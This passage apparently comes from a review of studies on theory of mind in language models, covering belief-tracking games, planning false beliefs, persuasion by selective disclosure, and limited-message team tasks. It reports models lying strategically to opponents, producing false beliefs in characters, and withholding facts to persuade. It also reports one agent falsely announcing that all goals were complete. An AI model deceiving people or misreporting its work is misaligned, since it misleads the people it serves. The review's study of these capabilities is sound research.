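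In the Self Knowledge scenarios, five of the seven models in the table scored exactly 50%, the score for choosing to pass every time. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box and the model's player leaves the room. The game is going to ask that player what is in the box. B is still in the room, so the right action is to ask B. GPT-5 chose to pass when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason in writing, it noted that the others had stayed behind and might have moved the apple, and it asked B.

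Passing isn't always a sign of overconfidence, though. If the player thinks the apple is still in the box with probability *p*, passing earns *p* points on average. Asking a truthful teammate earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, so asking is better only when *p* is below one half. A player who thinks the apple probably hasn't moved should therefore pass. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar calculation in one of its written attempts and passed.

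A question that doesn't involve payoffs gives better evidence. Ackerman asked the six models whether they knew for certain what the container held. Their average accuracy was 62%, compared with 95% for the same question about B. This supports the conclusion that the models had trouble recognising their own ignorance, however they interpreted the payoffs.

The models may have treated the scenario as an ordinary story, in which the narrator mentions everything that matters. In another attempt, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was that nothing could have changed because the text described no further events. But under the rules, the text leaves out whatever happens in the room while the player is outside. When the list of beliefs included a reminder that things can happen while the player is away, six of the seven models scored 100% on Self Knowledge.

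Models sometimes handle a partner's ignorance no better than their own. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two players a profession each and a list of four words, and asked them to choose the same word without communicating. In one condition, only the first player knew both professions. Both players should then have chosen the word that fitted the second player's profession, because the second player did not know the first's. With most of the 14 models, both players chose that word in only 20–30% of games, usually because the first player picked a word that the second had no reason to choose. Most of these models were small, with 31 billion weights or fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right almost every time.

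### Adding events and adding belief changes

A model might do well on Ackerman's tasks by matching each scenario to familiar patterns, without tracking anyone's beliefs. Ackerman tested this by making the scenarios harder in two ways. One set had extra events that were irrelevant to what the players believed. Another had extra changes in what someone knew or believed, and Ackerman compared it with scenarios that had the same number of events but fewer such changes.

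Suppose B leaves after seeing the apple in the bag. D takes the apple out, which makes B's belief false, and then puts it back, which makes the belief true again, so the right action is to pass. If D had used those two moves on a brick and a basket that nobody was going to ask about, the scenario would be just as long, but B's belief would have stayed true throughout.

Extra irrelevant events made little difference to the scores of the models without written reasoning. On Teammate Knowledge, for example, 22 of these models averaged 68% on the original scenarios and 70% on those with more events. Extra belief changes, however, lowered the scores of the models that had been succeeding at tasks about a teammate. Ackerman takes this as a sign that these models were tracking beliefs but could follow only a limited number of changes before acting.

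The comparison rules out length as the cause, but it doesn't fully separate beliefs from facts. D has to do something to the bag to make B's belief false, so even a model that followed only the bag's contents would have more to keep track of. A stricter test would have D make the same moves in two versions of the scenario, one with B in the room and one with B outside.

When models reasoned in writing, irrelevant events also lowered their scores somewhat, because the longer text gave them more chances to make mistakes. Extra belief changes did not lower these models' scores on Self Knowledge. Ackerman suggests that the models may solve that task without tracking beliefs as they change.

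### Producing a belief by moving people and objects

In Ackerman's game, a model can correct a belief by saying a few words. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapted ExploreToM, a program that generates stories and questions about belief, into a planning task called NCP-ExploreToM. The model receives a list of goals, including what certain characters should believe, and has to achieve them by moving people and objects rather than by speaking.

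One example asks for three things to be true at the end. Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in reception. Everyone and everything starts in the same room. A solution is:

1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she is away.

If the last two steps were swapped, Olivia would see the laptop being removed and the plan would fail. The model has to arrange events so that a character in Sally's position ends up with a false belief, whereas in the Sally–Anne test it answers a question about Sally.

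The model has six commands. They move a person into or out of a room, move an object to another room, put it in a container or take it out, and change a property such as the laptop's charge. The characters go where the model sends them and do nothing else.

A goal can concern an object's room, a person's room, an object's container or an object's property. A first-order belief about one of these subjects can be true or false. A second-order belief can also be true or false, as can the belief it is about, which gives four combinations. These six forms of belief and four subjects make 24 base goals. Slater and colleagues used all 24, plus 64 combinations of two and 32 of three. They set each of these 120 goals in five places, including a hotel, a wedding reception and a government building. Of the resulting 600 tasks, 440 involve at least one false belief.

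Each task also has a question version. A program generates a story that ends with all the goals achieved, and the model answers a question about each goal. For the laptop, the questions would be where Olivia thinks it is, where it really is and where Olivia is. The model passes only if it answers every question correctly, just as it must achieve every goal in the acting version.

| | True beliefs, acting | False beliefs, acting | False beliefs, answering |
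|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | Not tested |

(The true-belief column is calculated from the variances that Slater and colleagues report.) GPT-5 achieved the goals in about 80% of all tasks and was the only model to beat the human group. Its lead came entirely from tasks involving false beliefs, since people did slightly better on those involving true beliefs.

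The human group was 40 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They each did 15 tasks, so the human score reflects one person's single attempt at each task. They first had to pass two simple false-belief tasks, with up to five tries at each, which removed people who had not understood the game and so raised the group's average. People had done unexpectedly badly on a text version like the models', so the researchers switched to a display on which they could drag characters and objects around. GPT-5 therefore beat screened newcomers who had a more convenient interface than it had. People with practice, or with more at stake than an hourly payment, might well do better.

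GPT-5's overall success rate also varied more across the five settings than people's did, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points compared with about 1. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on associations with particular words and places. But each setting had only 120 tasks, so chance alone could produce a standard deviation of 3 or 4 points. People's consistency is probably partly luck, and some of GPT-5's variation may be too. The evidence that settings matter is stronger for the models as a group, which did worse at the wedding reception and better in the hotel than in the government building.

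### Why false beliefs are harder to produce

Every model, like the people, was better at producing true beliefs in characters than false ones. The model must let a character see what happens to produce a true belief, but to produce a false one it must show the character something and then change it out of sight. Slater and colleagues argue that even the true-belief goals require theory of mind, because the model must make sure the characters see the right events.

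The two Haiku models achieved more than 85% of the true-belief goals and almost none of the false-belief ones. Since all the characters start in the same room, a model that moves things without considering who is watching will often produce true beliefs anyway. A high score on the true-belief goals is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, and the false-belief goals are a better test of it.

Slater and colleagues call the difference a positive sign for safety, because models may be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. GPT-5, the most capable model, gives the least support for this, because its score fell by only 8 points from true to false beliefs, while the human participants' scores fell by about 35. The difference also measures how difficult deception is for models, not how reluctant they are to deceive, and further training may make it easier.

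### Acting compared with answering

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered more than 80% of the false-belief question sets correctly, but when they had to act to produce the same beliefs, they succeeded less than half the time. This is the familiar gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The gap also reflects the need to plan, because an action that achieves one goal can undo another, whereas the models can answer each question separately.

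GPT-5 did about equally well at both, and the small difference in favour of acting could be chance. It was not simply succeeding on the same easy tasks in both versions:

| False-belief tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both versions | 276 | 183 |
| Passed only the questions | 62 | 172 |
| Passed only the acting version | 74 | 26 |
| Failed both | 28 | 59 |

GPT-5 achieved 73% of the goals whose questions it had failed (74 of 102) and 82% of the goals whose questions it had answered correctly, so its answers would hardly have helped a tester predict which goals it would achieve. Sonnet's answers were more informative, since it achieved 31% of the goals whose questions it had failed and 52% of the others.

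Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's training as an agent may have made it better at tasks that call for action. The acting version may also be easier for a model that plans well, because the model can choose a short, simple series of events that gives Olivia a false belief. A model that answers questions has to follow whatever story the program generated.

Even the acting version doesn't show whether a model would notice unprompted that a belief matters, because its goals name the beliefs, as a story test does.

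### Persuading a target whose wishes are hidden

The earlier *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about models' ability to plan changes in belief. It uses a persuasion game called MindGames, in which the target is a simple program that chooses among three proposals, for instance about AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as development speed and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. Two of the missing facts would persuade the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but all four would lead it to choose a different one. So the persuader has to disclose some facts and withhold others. The target will say what it knows and likes if asked, but it volunteers nothing and ignores rhetoric.

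A persuader could also succeed by luck. If it discloses *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of success is

*P* = (7/9)<sup>*n*</sup> [1 − 2(6/7)<sup>*n*</sup> + (5/7)<sup>*n*</sup>]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that would spoil the plan. The part in brackets is the chance that both useful facts come up, given that the harmful ones do not. *P* reaches its maximum of 7.5% at six disclosures, and the researchers rounded this up to a baseline of 10%.

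The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in revealed games, but has to find out by asking in hidden ones. OpenAI's o1-preview persuaded the target in 78% of revealed games, but did not reliably beat the baseline in hidden games. The 124 human participants succeeded in 22% of revealed games and 29% of hidden ones. Moore and colleagues conclude that people can plan with theory of mind and that the models lack this ability.

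The human scores are weak evidence for such a sharp contrast. Some people persuaded the target every time and others never did, and the researchers suspect that many participants had trouble reading and understanding the instructions. People also did no better when they could see the target's wishes, which suggests they made little use of the information.

Changes to the prompt suggest a narrower weakness, which is that the models rarely asked the target what it knew and wanted. When the format made o1-preview choose on every turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80% of 20 games. When given an example of a successful game, it won 60%. It could use the target's answers to plan, but did not ask for them often enough on its own.

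In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the same group found this pattern again with OpenAI's later model o3. It succeeded in 65% of revealed games and 6% of hidden ones. In hidden games, o3 asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game compared with 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts.

These results fit with GPT-5's success at moving people and laptops around. That task resembles the revealed condition, because the model sees every event and directs every movement, so it can work out exactly what each character has seen. The hidden condition is closer to Ackerman's Self Knowledge task, because the model first has to notice that it is missing information and then ask for it. The newest reasoning models can do this in Ackerman's game, but neither persuasion study tested a model newer than o3, so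 the studies don't show whether newer models would also do better at hidden persuasion.

Moore and colleagues also replaced the program with people who played roles with assigned preferences. In hidden games, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. In revealed games, o3 did clearly better, succeeding 66% of the time compared with 35% for humans. But o3 asked almost nothing about its targets in the hidden games, and its arguments would have persuaded the original program only 2% of the time. People often say what they want without being asked, and they may give in when two options look equally good. Successful persuasion is therefore poor evidence that the persuader has worked out what the other person was thinking.

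Small samples also make the results from these games less certain. The researchers dropped 182 of 413 games because the target had not started with the option that best suited the assigned preferences, which left between 35 and 62 games per condition. In a third experiment, where targets acted on their own preferences, o3's 94% success rate in revealed games was based on 18 games.

### What written reasoning contributes

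Reasoning models in Ackerman's game often restate the events and review what each player saw before they act. In one scenario, C puts an orange in the bag while everyone is present, and then B and C leave. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange when it answered without written reasoning. When it reasoned in writing, it noted that B had been there when the orange went in and chose to pass.

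The reasoning contained roughly the same list of beliefs that Ackerman had supplied in the control experiment, and the list helped in the same way. Once the text states that B saw the orange, the model can read this when it chooses an action instead of working it out in the same step. An agent that reasons like this before each move still has functional theory of mind in Riemer and colleagues' sense. However, its success is weaker evidence of what the model can work out without the text, and an agent that has to respond immediately may not benefit.

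It is also unclear how much of the reasoning the model needs, since the restated facts alone might trigger a familiar response. Ackerman found that models did better on Self Knowledge when their reasoning referred to the player as "I" and worse when it used "you", which suggests that taking the player's point of view helps. But the correlation does not show that the pronoun caused the difference. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in the first person in two nearly identical scenarios, but asked B in one and passed in the other.

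Reasoning models have a mixed record on question-and-answer tests. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with four non-reasoning models. On a test with beliefs up to the fourth order, DeepSeek-R1 scored 55% and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 scored 69%. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning can hurt performance.

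Part of the harm may come from the test's limit of 2,048 tokens on most answers. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about where that limit would cut off English text, so some of these responses may have ended before the model reached its answer. This would also help explain why scores improved when the researchers stopped the reasoning early and made the model answer.

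Telling a model how deeply to reason is less useful than having it work through the facts. *Belief Without Behavior* reports that, in the treasure game, instructing 16 vision-language models to reason at a particular order of belief did not reliably change their behavior. Most of the models did not give coherent signals about where the treasure was, and their partners often failed to act on the signals they received.

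Written reasoning also made models better at deceiving opponents. Suppose C knows that the bag holds an apple and is about to be asked what is in it. By telling C that it holds a brick, the model gives up half a point for a chance to deprive the other team of a whole one. Models that reasoned in writing lied more often and were better at saving their lies for opponents who would otherwise have answered correctly. The rules allow lying, so this is evidence of skill at the game, not of how the models would behave elsewhere. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less often than their predecessors, which Ackerman thinks may be because the companies tried to train the models' character.

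## Coordinating with partners when messages are limited

In Ackerman's game, the model could give up half a point to send a message. Teams can also face a fixed limit, such as one or two messages per member for the whole task. An agent then has to work out which of its facts a partner is missing and send that fact before the partner acts.

### Private facts in a shared house

For *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 300 household tasks around limits on messaging. Two to four language-model agents, usually three, move through a simulated house. They all read the same general instructions, such as to get the house ready for an inspection, and each agent also receives private facts, called secrets. A secret may name a room the agent can't enter, the exact cabinet where an object belongs, or the teammates the agent can message. Secrets never include advice on how to coordinate.

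Every task keeps agents out of some rooms and caps the number of messages, and 57% of tasks also restrict who can message whom. In about one in six tasks, an agent can operate something in another room but can't see the result. Half the tasks are purely cooperative. In the other half, agents also have private goals and must divide their turns and messages between those and the shared goal.

The team solves a task if all the required physical conditions hold at the end, for example that a picture frame is on the right cabinet and the fridge is open. What the agents know at that point doesn't affect this score. The researchers test this knowledge separately, with questions after the run.

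### Writing down who knows what

To specify what agents have to know, Juneja and colleagues use a knowledge operator, *K*. If *φ* is a fact, such as the bowl being on the table, *K*<sub>B</sub>(*φ*) means that agent B knows it, because B has either seen it or received a message about it. Operators can be nested:

| Expression | Meaning | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| *φ* | The bowl is on the table | 0 |
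| *K*<sub>B</sub>(*φ*) | B knows that the bowl is on the table | 1 |
| *K*<sub>A</sub>(*K*<sub>B</sub>(*φ*)) | A knows that B knows it | 2 |
| *K*<sub>C</sub>(*K*<sub>A</sub>(*K*<sub>B</sub>(*φ*))) | C knows that A knows that B knows it | 3 |

The depth is one higher than the order of the matching Sally–Anne question, because the outermost *K* represents the knowledge of the agent doing the reasoning. For example, answering a first-order question about Sally requires knowing what Sally believes, which takes two levels. The tasks go up to depth 3, and a little over a third reach it.

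A planning program checks that each goal is achievable. It can't handle *K* directly, so a compiler turns each statement about knowledge into an ordinary fact that seeing something or getting a message can make true. Suppose the goal is for Agent 0 to know that Agent 1 knows where the bowl is, and Agent 1 has two messages. The planner finds this solution:

1. Agent 1 puts the bowl on the table.
2. Agent 1 sees it there, so Agent 1 knows the fact.
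3. Agent 1 uses its first message to tell Agent 0 where the bowl is.
4. Agent 1 uses its second message to tell Agent 0 that it knows this.

A person would not need the last message, since anyone who reports where a bowl is presumably knows its location. The planner therefore tends to overestimate how many messages a team needs. This error is safe when the purpose is to rule out impossible tasks.

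### Revealing every secret

A team can also fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as when an agent can't find or open a cabinet. Juneja and colleagues therefore ran each candidate task with every secret revealed to every agent, and rejected it if the agents still failed. Without this control, 51% of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information. In the actual test, the agents got twice as many turns and messages as in the control run.

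The control is good evidence that the accepted tasks were hard because the information was divided up. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, because one model's success with full information doesn't show that other models could manage the physical work. Juneja and colleagues say that future work should separate physical skill from coordination more fully in weaker models.

Telling agents how to coordinate also helped. When the researchers relaxed their rule against advice and let secrets include instructions, such as asking one agent to open the fridge and passing the result to another, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Hints had a similar effect in Thinking for Doing.

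### A picture frame on the wrong cabinet

In one failed run, a fact arrived too late. Agent 0 knows that a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen, but it can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is on a stool in a closet that it can't enter. Agent 2 knows neither fact but can enter both rooms. The designers planned the task for one message per agent, but the test allowed each agent two.

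Agent 0 should tell a teammate about cabinet 43 immediately. Instead, the run goes like this:

1. On turns 1 to 4, Agent 0 searches for objects and walks between rooms without sending a message.
2. On turn 5, Agent 1 asks Agent 2 to fetch the frame and put it on cabinet 40, which is a guess.
3. On turn 10, Agent 2 puts the frame on cabinet 40.
4. On turn 13, Agent 1 uses its last message to announce that all the goals are complete.
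5. On turn 16, Agent 0 finally asks Agent 2 to move the frame to cabinet 43, but the run is about to end.

Agent 0 had the decisive fact from the start but didn't anticipate that its teammates would go ahead without it. Agent 1's mistake was like those in Ackerman's Self Knowledge scenarios. It passed on a guess as fact instead of noticing that it didn't know the right cabinet and asking. By turn 13, Agent 1 falsely believed that the frame was where it belonged. The *K* operator can't express this false belief, only that Agent 1 lacked the correct information.

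### Five kinds of failure

Juneja and colleagues read through 40 failed runs and attributed 37 of them (93%) to breakdowns in coordinating knowledge. They describe five patterns:

- Withholding a fact until too late (7 runs), as with the picture frame.
- Finishing a job without telling the teammate who needs to know (8 runs). One agent opened a fridge on turn 3, then sent a message on turn 19 that listed several objects but left out the fridge.
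- Wasting messages (4 runs). One agent knew which table a glass belonged on and could message only Agent 1. It tried to message Agent 0 and was blocked, used its message to Agent 1 on a chest that needed closing, and then tried Agent 0 again.
- Ignoring a partner's limits. One agent twice asked a partner to put a bowl down in a kitchen that the partner couldn't enter.
- Mishandling private goals, either by damaging the shared plan or by revealing the private goal so early that others could block it.

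The paper gives no counts for the last two patterns. If each run had only one label, they would together account for the remaining 18 runs.

The second pattern can't be the whole reason for a failure, because the score depends only on physical conditions. The fridge was open, so failing to mention it did not lower the team's score. The agents in that run were still looking for a bottle, which is a more likely reason for the failure. The audit therefore shows that coordination mistakes were common in failed runs, but not that each mistake caused the failure. It also doesn't compare failed runs with successful ones, where agents may have made some of the same mistakes.

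Whether revealing a private goal is a mistake depends on what people want from the agent. In one run, the agents shared a goal of leaving the fridge open, but two of them each had a private goal of leaving it closed. Both told their teammates about the conflict in their first messages. Juneja and colleagues count this as a failure to foresee how others will respond. For an assistant that works with people, however, disclosing a conflict of interest would usually be good.

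### Acting and answering on two sets of tasks

After each run, the researchers asked the agents what their teammates knew, for example whether a teammate would report that a certain cabinet was open. They tested seven models three times per task, on a standard set and a hard set. The table shows the average success rate for a single run:

| Model | Standard, acting | Standard, answering | Hard, acting | Hard, answering |
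|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

(An asterisk marks models with some missing runs, which the researchers counted as failures.)

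No model solved any hard task in all three runs, although the models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what partners know but can't reliably use that knowledge.

The zero exaggerates the gap because it counts only tasks that a model solved in all three runs, while the 45.0% is an average over single runs. The like-for-like comparisons are 5.2% with 45.0% on single runs, and 0% with about 16% on three successes out of three. The gap is still large, but the zero adds little information beyond the 5.2% average, since a model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts would succeed three times in a row only about once in 8,000 tries.

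The scores are also low partly because the tasks were designed and selected to be hard for models. An AI coding agent wrote them after looking at examples. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had already failed 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% of those for the hard set. The researchers then accepted a task only if the model used for checking failed it when secrets were private and solved it when they were revealed. But the tasks were also hard for the two Gemini models, whose failures weren't used to supply examples. Both fell from around 40% on the standard set to under 7% on the hard one.

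On the standard set, the gap between acting and answering disappears. Four models acted better than they answered, one did equally well at both, and two answered better. On the hard set, acting fell by about 13 points on average, but answering rose by 26. Harder teamwork shouldn't make belief questions easier, so the two sets probably differ in their questions too, and easier questions may explain some of the gap. The answer format may also matter, since a model has to name the right relation and list the objects in the right order. DeepSeek-v3.2's jump from 0% to 36.7% looks more like the result of formatting problems or missing runs than of better understanding.

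The results also seem to come from far fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. Each set has 150 tasks, but the percentages for all three runs are multiples of 2.5%, or one task in 40. The separate scores are consistent with 22 cooperative tasks and 18 with private goals, and the margins of error are consistent with 120 attempts per model. A model that solved none of 40 tasks reliably might still solve up to about 7% of similar tasks reliably. The experiment gives good evidence that these models often mishandled limited messages, but it doesn't establish a general gap between knowing what partners know and acting on it.

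### Hints that an eavesdropper can hear

When messages are limited, an agent has to choose what to tell its partner. If an opponent is also listening, the agent has to consider two listeners who know different things. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests this with the board game Decrypto, in which Alice and Bob play against Eve.

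Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. On each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits and gives one hint for each digit. Bob and Eve hear the hints and guess the code separately. All three players then see the code and both guesses. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they last eight turns. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she can see which hints went with each digit on earlier turns.

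Suppose the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane. On the first turn, the code is 2-3-4 and Alice's hints are "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". On the second turn, the code is 4-1-3, and her hints are "two", "clone" and "AC/DC":

| Hint | How Bob can decode it | What Eve has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| two | A geometric plane has two dimensions, so digit 4 | "Takeoff" suggests flying, not geometry |
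| clone | GitHub users "star" and "clone" projects, and *Star Wars* has clone troopers, so digit 1 | No earlier hint for digit 1 |
| AC/DC | The band recorded "Thunderstruck", so digit 3 | A rock band fits "bass", which was digit 2 |

Alice's choice depends on what she thinks Bob knows. Lupu and colleagues wrote these hints for readers they expected to know some geometry and perhaps GitHub, or at least *Star Wars*.

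Bob has a problem too, because AC/DC could also be a hint for jazz. Lupu and colleagues use a formula from the study of how people interpret language to show why he should consider Eve:

*P*<sub>Bob</sub>(*m* | *u*) ∝ *P*<sub>Lit</sub>(*m* | *u*)<sup>*λβ*</sup> (1 − *P*<sub>Eve</sub>(*m* | *u*))<sup>*λε*</sup>

Here *m* is a possible code and *u* is the set of hints. *P*<sub>Lit</sub> is the probability that someone who knew the keywords and took the hints literally would choose *m*. *P*<sub>Eve</sub> is the probability that Eve would guess *m*. The weights *β* and *ε* reflect how much a wrong guess by Bob and a right guess by Eve, respectively, would matter on this turn, and *λ* reflects how carefully Alice chooses her hints.

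Suppose the first two hints are clear, so Bob has to choose between 4-1-3 (thunder) and 4-1-2 (jazz). At face value, he finds them equally likely. He thinks Eve has a 30% chance of guessing 4-1-2, because of "bass", and a 10% chance of guessing 4-1-3. With all the weights set to 1, thunder gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and jazz gets 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so Bob should now give thunder a probability of 56%. If Alice had meant jazz, she would probably have avoided a hint that Eve could connect with "bass".

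To reason this way, Bob needs a second-order belief about what Alice thinks Eve will guess. He can ignore Eve on the eighth turn if she has never guessed right, because a single correct guess can no longer lose the game. Then *ε* is zero and the last part of the formula drops out.

*SNEAK* (2026) contains a simpler problem of the same kind. A player sees a list of words, such as kitchen appliances, and knows that the secret word is "fridge". The player writes a message of up to five words that another player who knows the secret will recognise, but that doesn't make the answer obvious to anyone else. The instructions for human writers warn against messages that almost anyone could decode and messages that rely on a purely personal association.

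### Programs that coordinate only with their own kind

Lupu and colleagues compared language models with two simple specialist agents written for this game, GloVe and Word2Vec, which are named after the word embeddings they use. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. As Alice, a specialist agent picks a hint at random from the words closest to the keyword and rejects any that are closer to another keyword. As Bob, it matches each hint to the closest keyword. As Eve, it compares new hints with the average of the earlier hints for each digit.

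If Alice and Bob use the same embedding, Bob never makes a mistake. With different embeddings, they do well only if Alice chooses hints close to the keyword. In GloVe, for example, "oil" is the 50th-closest hint to "fire", but in Word2Vec it isn't among the closest thousand. When Alice could choose from more than the 128 closest words, most games between GloVe and Word2Vec ended because Bob guessed wrong twice.

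For the main tests, the researchers limited Alice to the 16 closest words. With this limit, the programs played well together even when they used different embeddings, and they beat all the language-model teams tested, including GPT-4o. But teams of one program and one language model made more mistakes than teams of two programs or two language models.

The programs coordinate well without representing anyone's beliefs, because they follow the same rule and mostly agree on which words are related. A good score with a similar partner is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, and games with an unfamiliar partner are more informative.

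### Replaying games between people

To test coordination with unfamiliar partners, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which people played Alice and Bob against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. They then replayed the games with a language model or program in place of the human Bob, keeping the human hints and Eve's guesses the same.

| Player as Bob | Wrong guesses in ten games | Games won | Average length |
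|---|---|---|---|
| Person (original games) | 11 | 40% | 6.9 turns |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 12.7 | 17% | 6.6 turns |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.5 turns |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.2 turns |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 18.7 | 3% | 4.7 turns |
| GloVe | 20 | 0% | 3.1 turns |
| Word2Vec | 20 | 0% | 2.7 turns |

(The language models' figures are averages over three sets of replays.)

Each game stops at two wrong guesses, so the worst possible total is 20 wrong guesses. The programs that had coordinated well with each other lost every game with a human partner. Only Claude 3.7 came close to human performance.

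The replays put the models at a disadvantage because the human Alice wrote her hints for a human Bob. In a live game, she might have noticed which kinds of hint her partner misunderstood and changed her approach. The differences in games won are also uncertain because there were only ten games. The number of wrong guesses is better evidence, and most models made many more than the people did.

The models did better as Eve. With Claude 3.7 or DeepSeek-R1 in that role, the human teams would have won only 20% of their games, compared with 40% in the original games. But they would also have won only 20% against the GloVe program. Eve can often succeed by matching new hints to old ones, which requires little insight into Alice or Bob.

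Poorly worded prompts probably don't explain the low scores. Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts with two Llama models and found that results depended much more on model size than on wording.

### The Smarties box and the three mountains

The researchers also used Decrypto to adapt two classic experiments from child psychology. In the first, the unexpected-contents task, a child opens a box of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and finds pencils inside. An adult then asks what the child thought was in the box before opening it, and what another child who hasn't looked inside would think. Young children often answer "pencils" to both questions.

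In the Decrypto version, the model plays Eve. The keywords take the place of the pencils, and the earlier hints take the place of the box. The researchers ask three questions, each in a separate prompt:

- A: What do you think the four keywords are?
- B: Here are the keywords. What did you think they were before you saw them?
- C: Here are the keywords. What would a second eavesdropper, who has not seen them, think they were?

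They used only turns on which the model's answer to A was wrong. A model passed the weak version of the test if its answer to B or C differed from the real keywords. Most models did well, and Llama 3.1-70B, from 2024, slightly outscored newer reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1. To pass the strong version, a model had to give exactly the same answer to B or C as it gave to A. No model did this more than 10% of the time.

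The strong version is a doubtful test of theory of mind. A child asked what they used to think can remember it, but the model answers question B without its answer to A in the prompt, so it has to reconstruct its own guess. Even a perfect reasoner could fail question C, because a second eavesdropper might sensibly guess different words. The low scores show that the models' guesses were inconsistent, not that the models failed to understand that someone can be wrong.

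The second experiment is based on Jean Piaget's three-mountains task, in which a child has to say how a model landscape looks from someone else's seat. In Decrypto, the researchers ask Alice to predict Eve's guess just after Alice gives her hints. Eve guessed the code on about 52% of turns. All the models except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that she would guess it on almost every turn, even the first, when she knows nothing about the keywords and has only a 1-in-24 chance. The problem remained when the prompt emphasised that Eve did not know the keywords.

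Llama 3.1-70B did better on this measure, recognising that Eve would sometimes be wrong, but it predicted her exact guess less accurately than the other models did. Both can be true because an Alice who always predicts that Eve will guess the correct code will be right whenever Eve is, which is about half the time. She could therefore score well on accuracy without considering what Eve knows.

The newer models' answers also suggest a problem with how they chose their hints. If Alice expected Eve to guess the code, she should have picked less obvious hints. Either the models didn't consider Eve when choosing hints, or they misunderstood the later question and gave the correct code instead of a prediction.

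The abstract of the 2026 ICML version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* repeats the finding that newer reasoning models did worse on these experiments, but it doesn't name the models. It also makes a more cautious claim about the game, that models lag behind people and the simple programs "on key game metrics". The evidence for named models therefore covers only models from early 2025 or before, and it doesn't show that today's reasoning models have the same weakness.

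### Choosing the same word without a message

Partners who can't communicate at all can still coordinate if one option stands out to both of them. Such an option is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Players have to find one in the word-choice game by Rocca and colleagues, where the word that stands out depends on what they know about each other's professions.

In one scenario, the first player is a tailor and the second is a surgeon. Both see the words "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle" in random order. The prompt tells each player what the other knows, and there are three conditions:

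| Who knows the other's profession | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for a word that suits a tailor, so the tailor should adapt |
| Neither player | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Two players choosing at random would pick the same word 25% of the time and both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. The researchers ran ten such scenarios, pairing each model with a copy of itself. They used three different prompts, asking the model to answer immediately, reason step by step, or think about what the other player knew.

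Models did best when both players knew everything, but even then most of them reached the expected word in fewer than half their games. When neither player knew the other's profession, they almost always failed with the first two prompts. With the third, most reached the expected word in 10–30% of games. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was nearly perfect in the other two conditions, struggled in this one without the third prompt. In most failures, at least one player chose the word for its own profession, as if the other player could see why it stood out.

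This mistake resembles the newer models' mistake about Eve in Decrypto, where they attributed their own knowledge to someone else. In the word game, though, the model doesn't have to work out who knows what, because that information is in the prompt. Rocca and colleagues also found many failed games in which the written reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly, but the players still chose different words.

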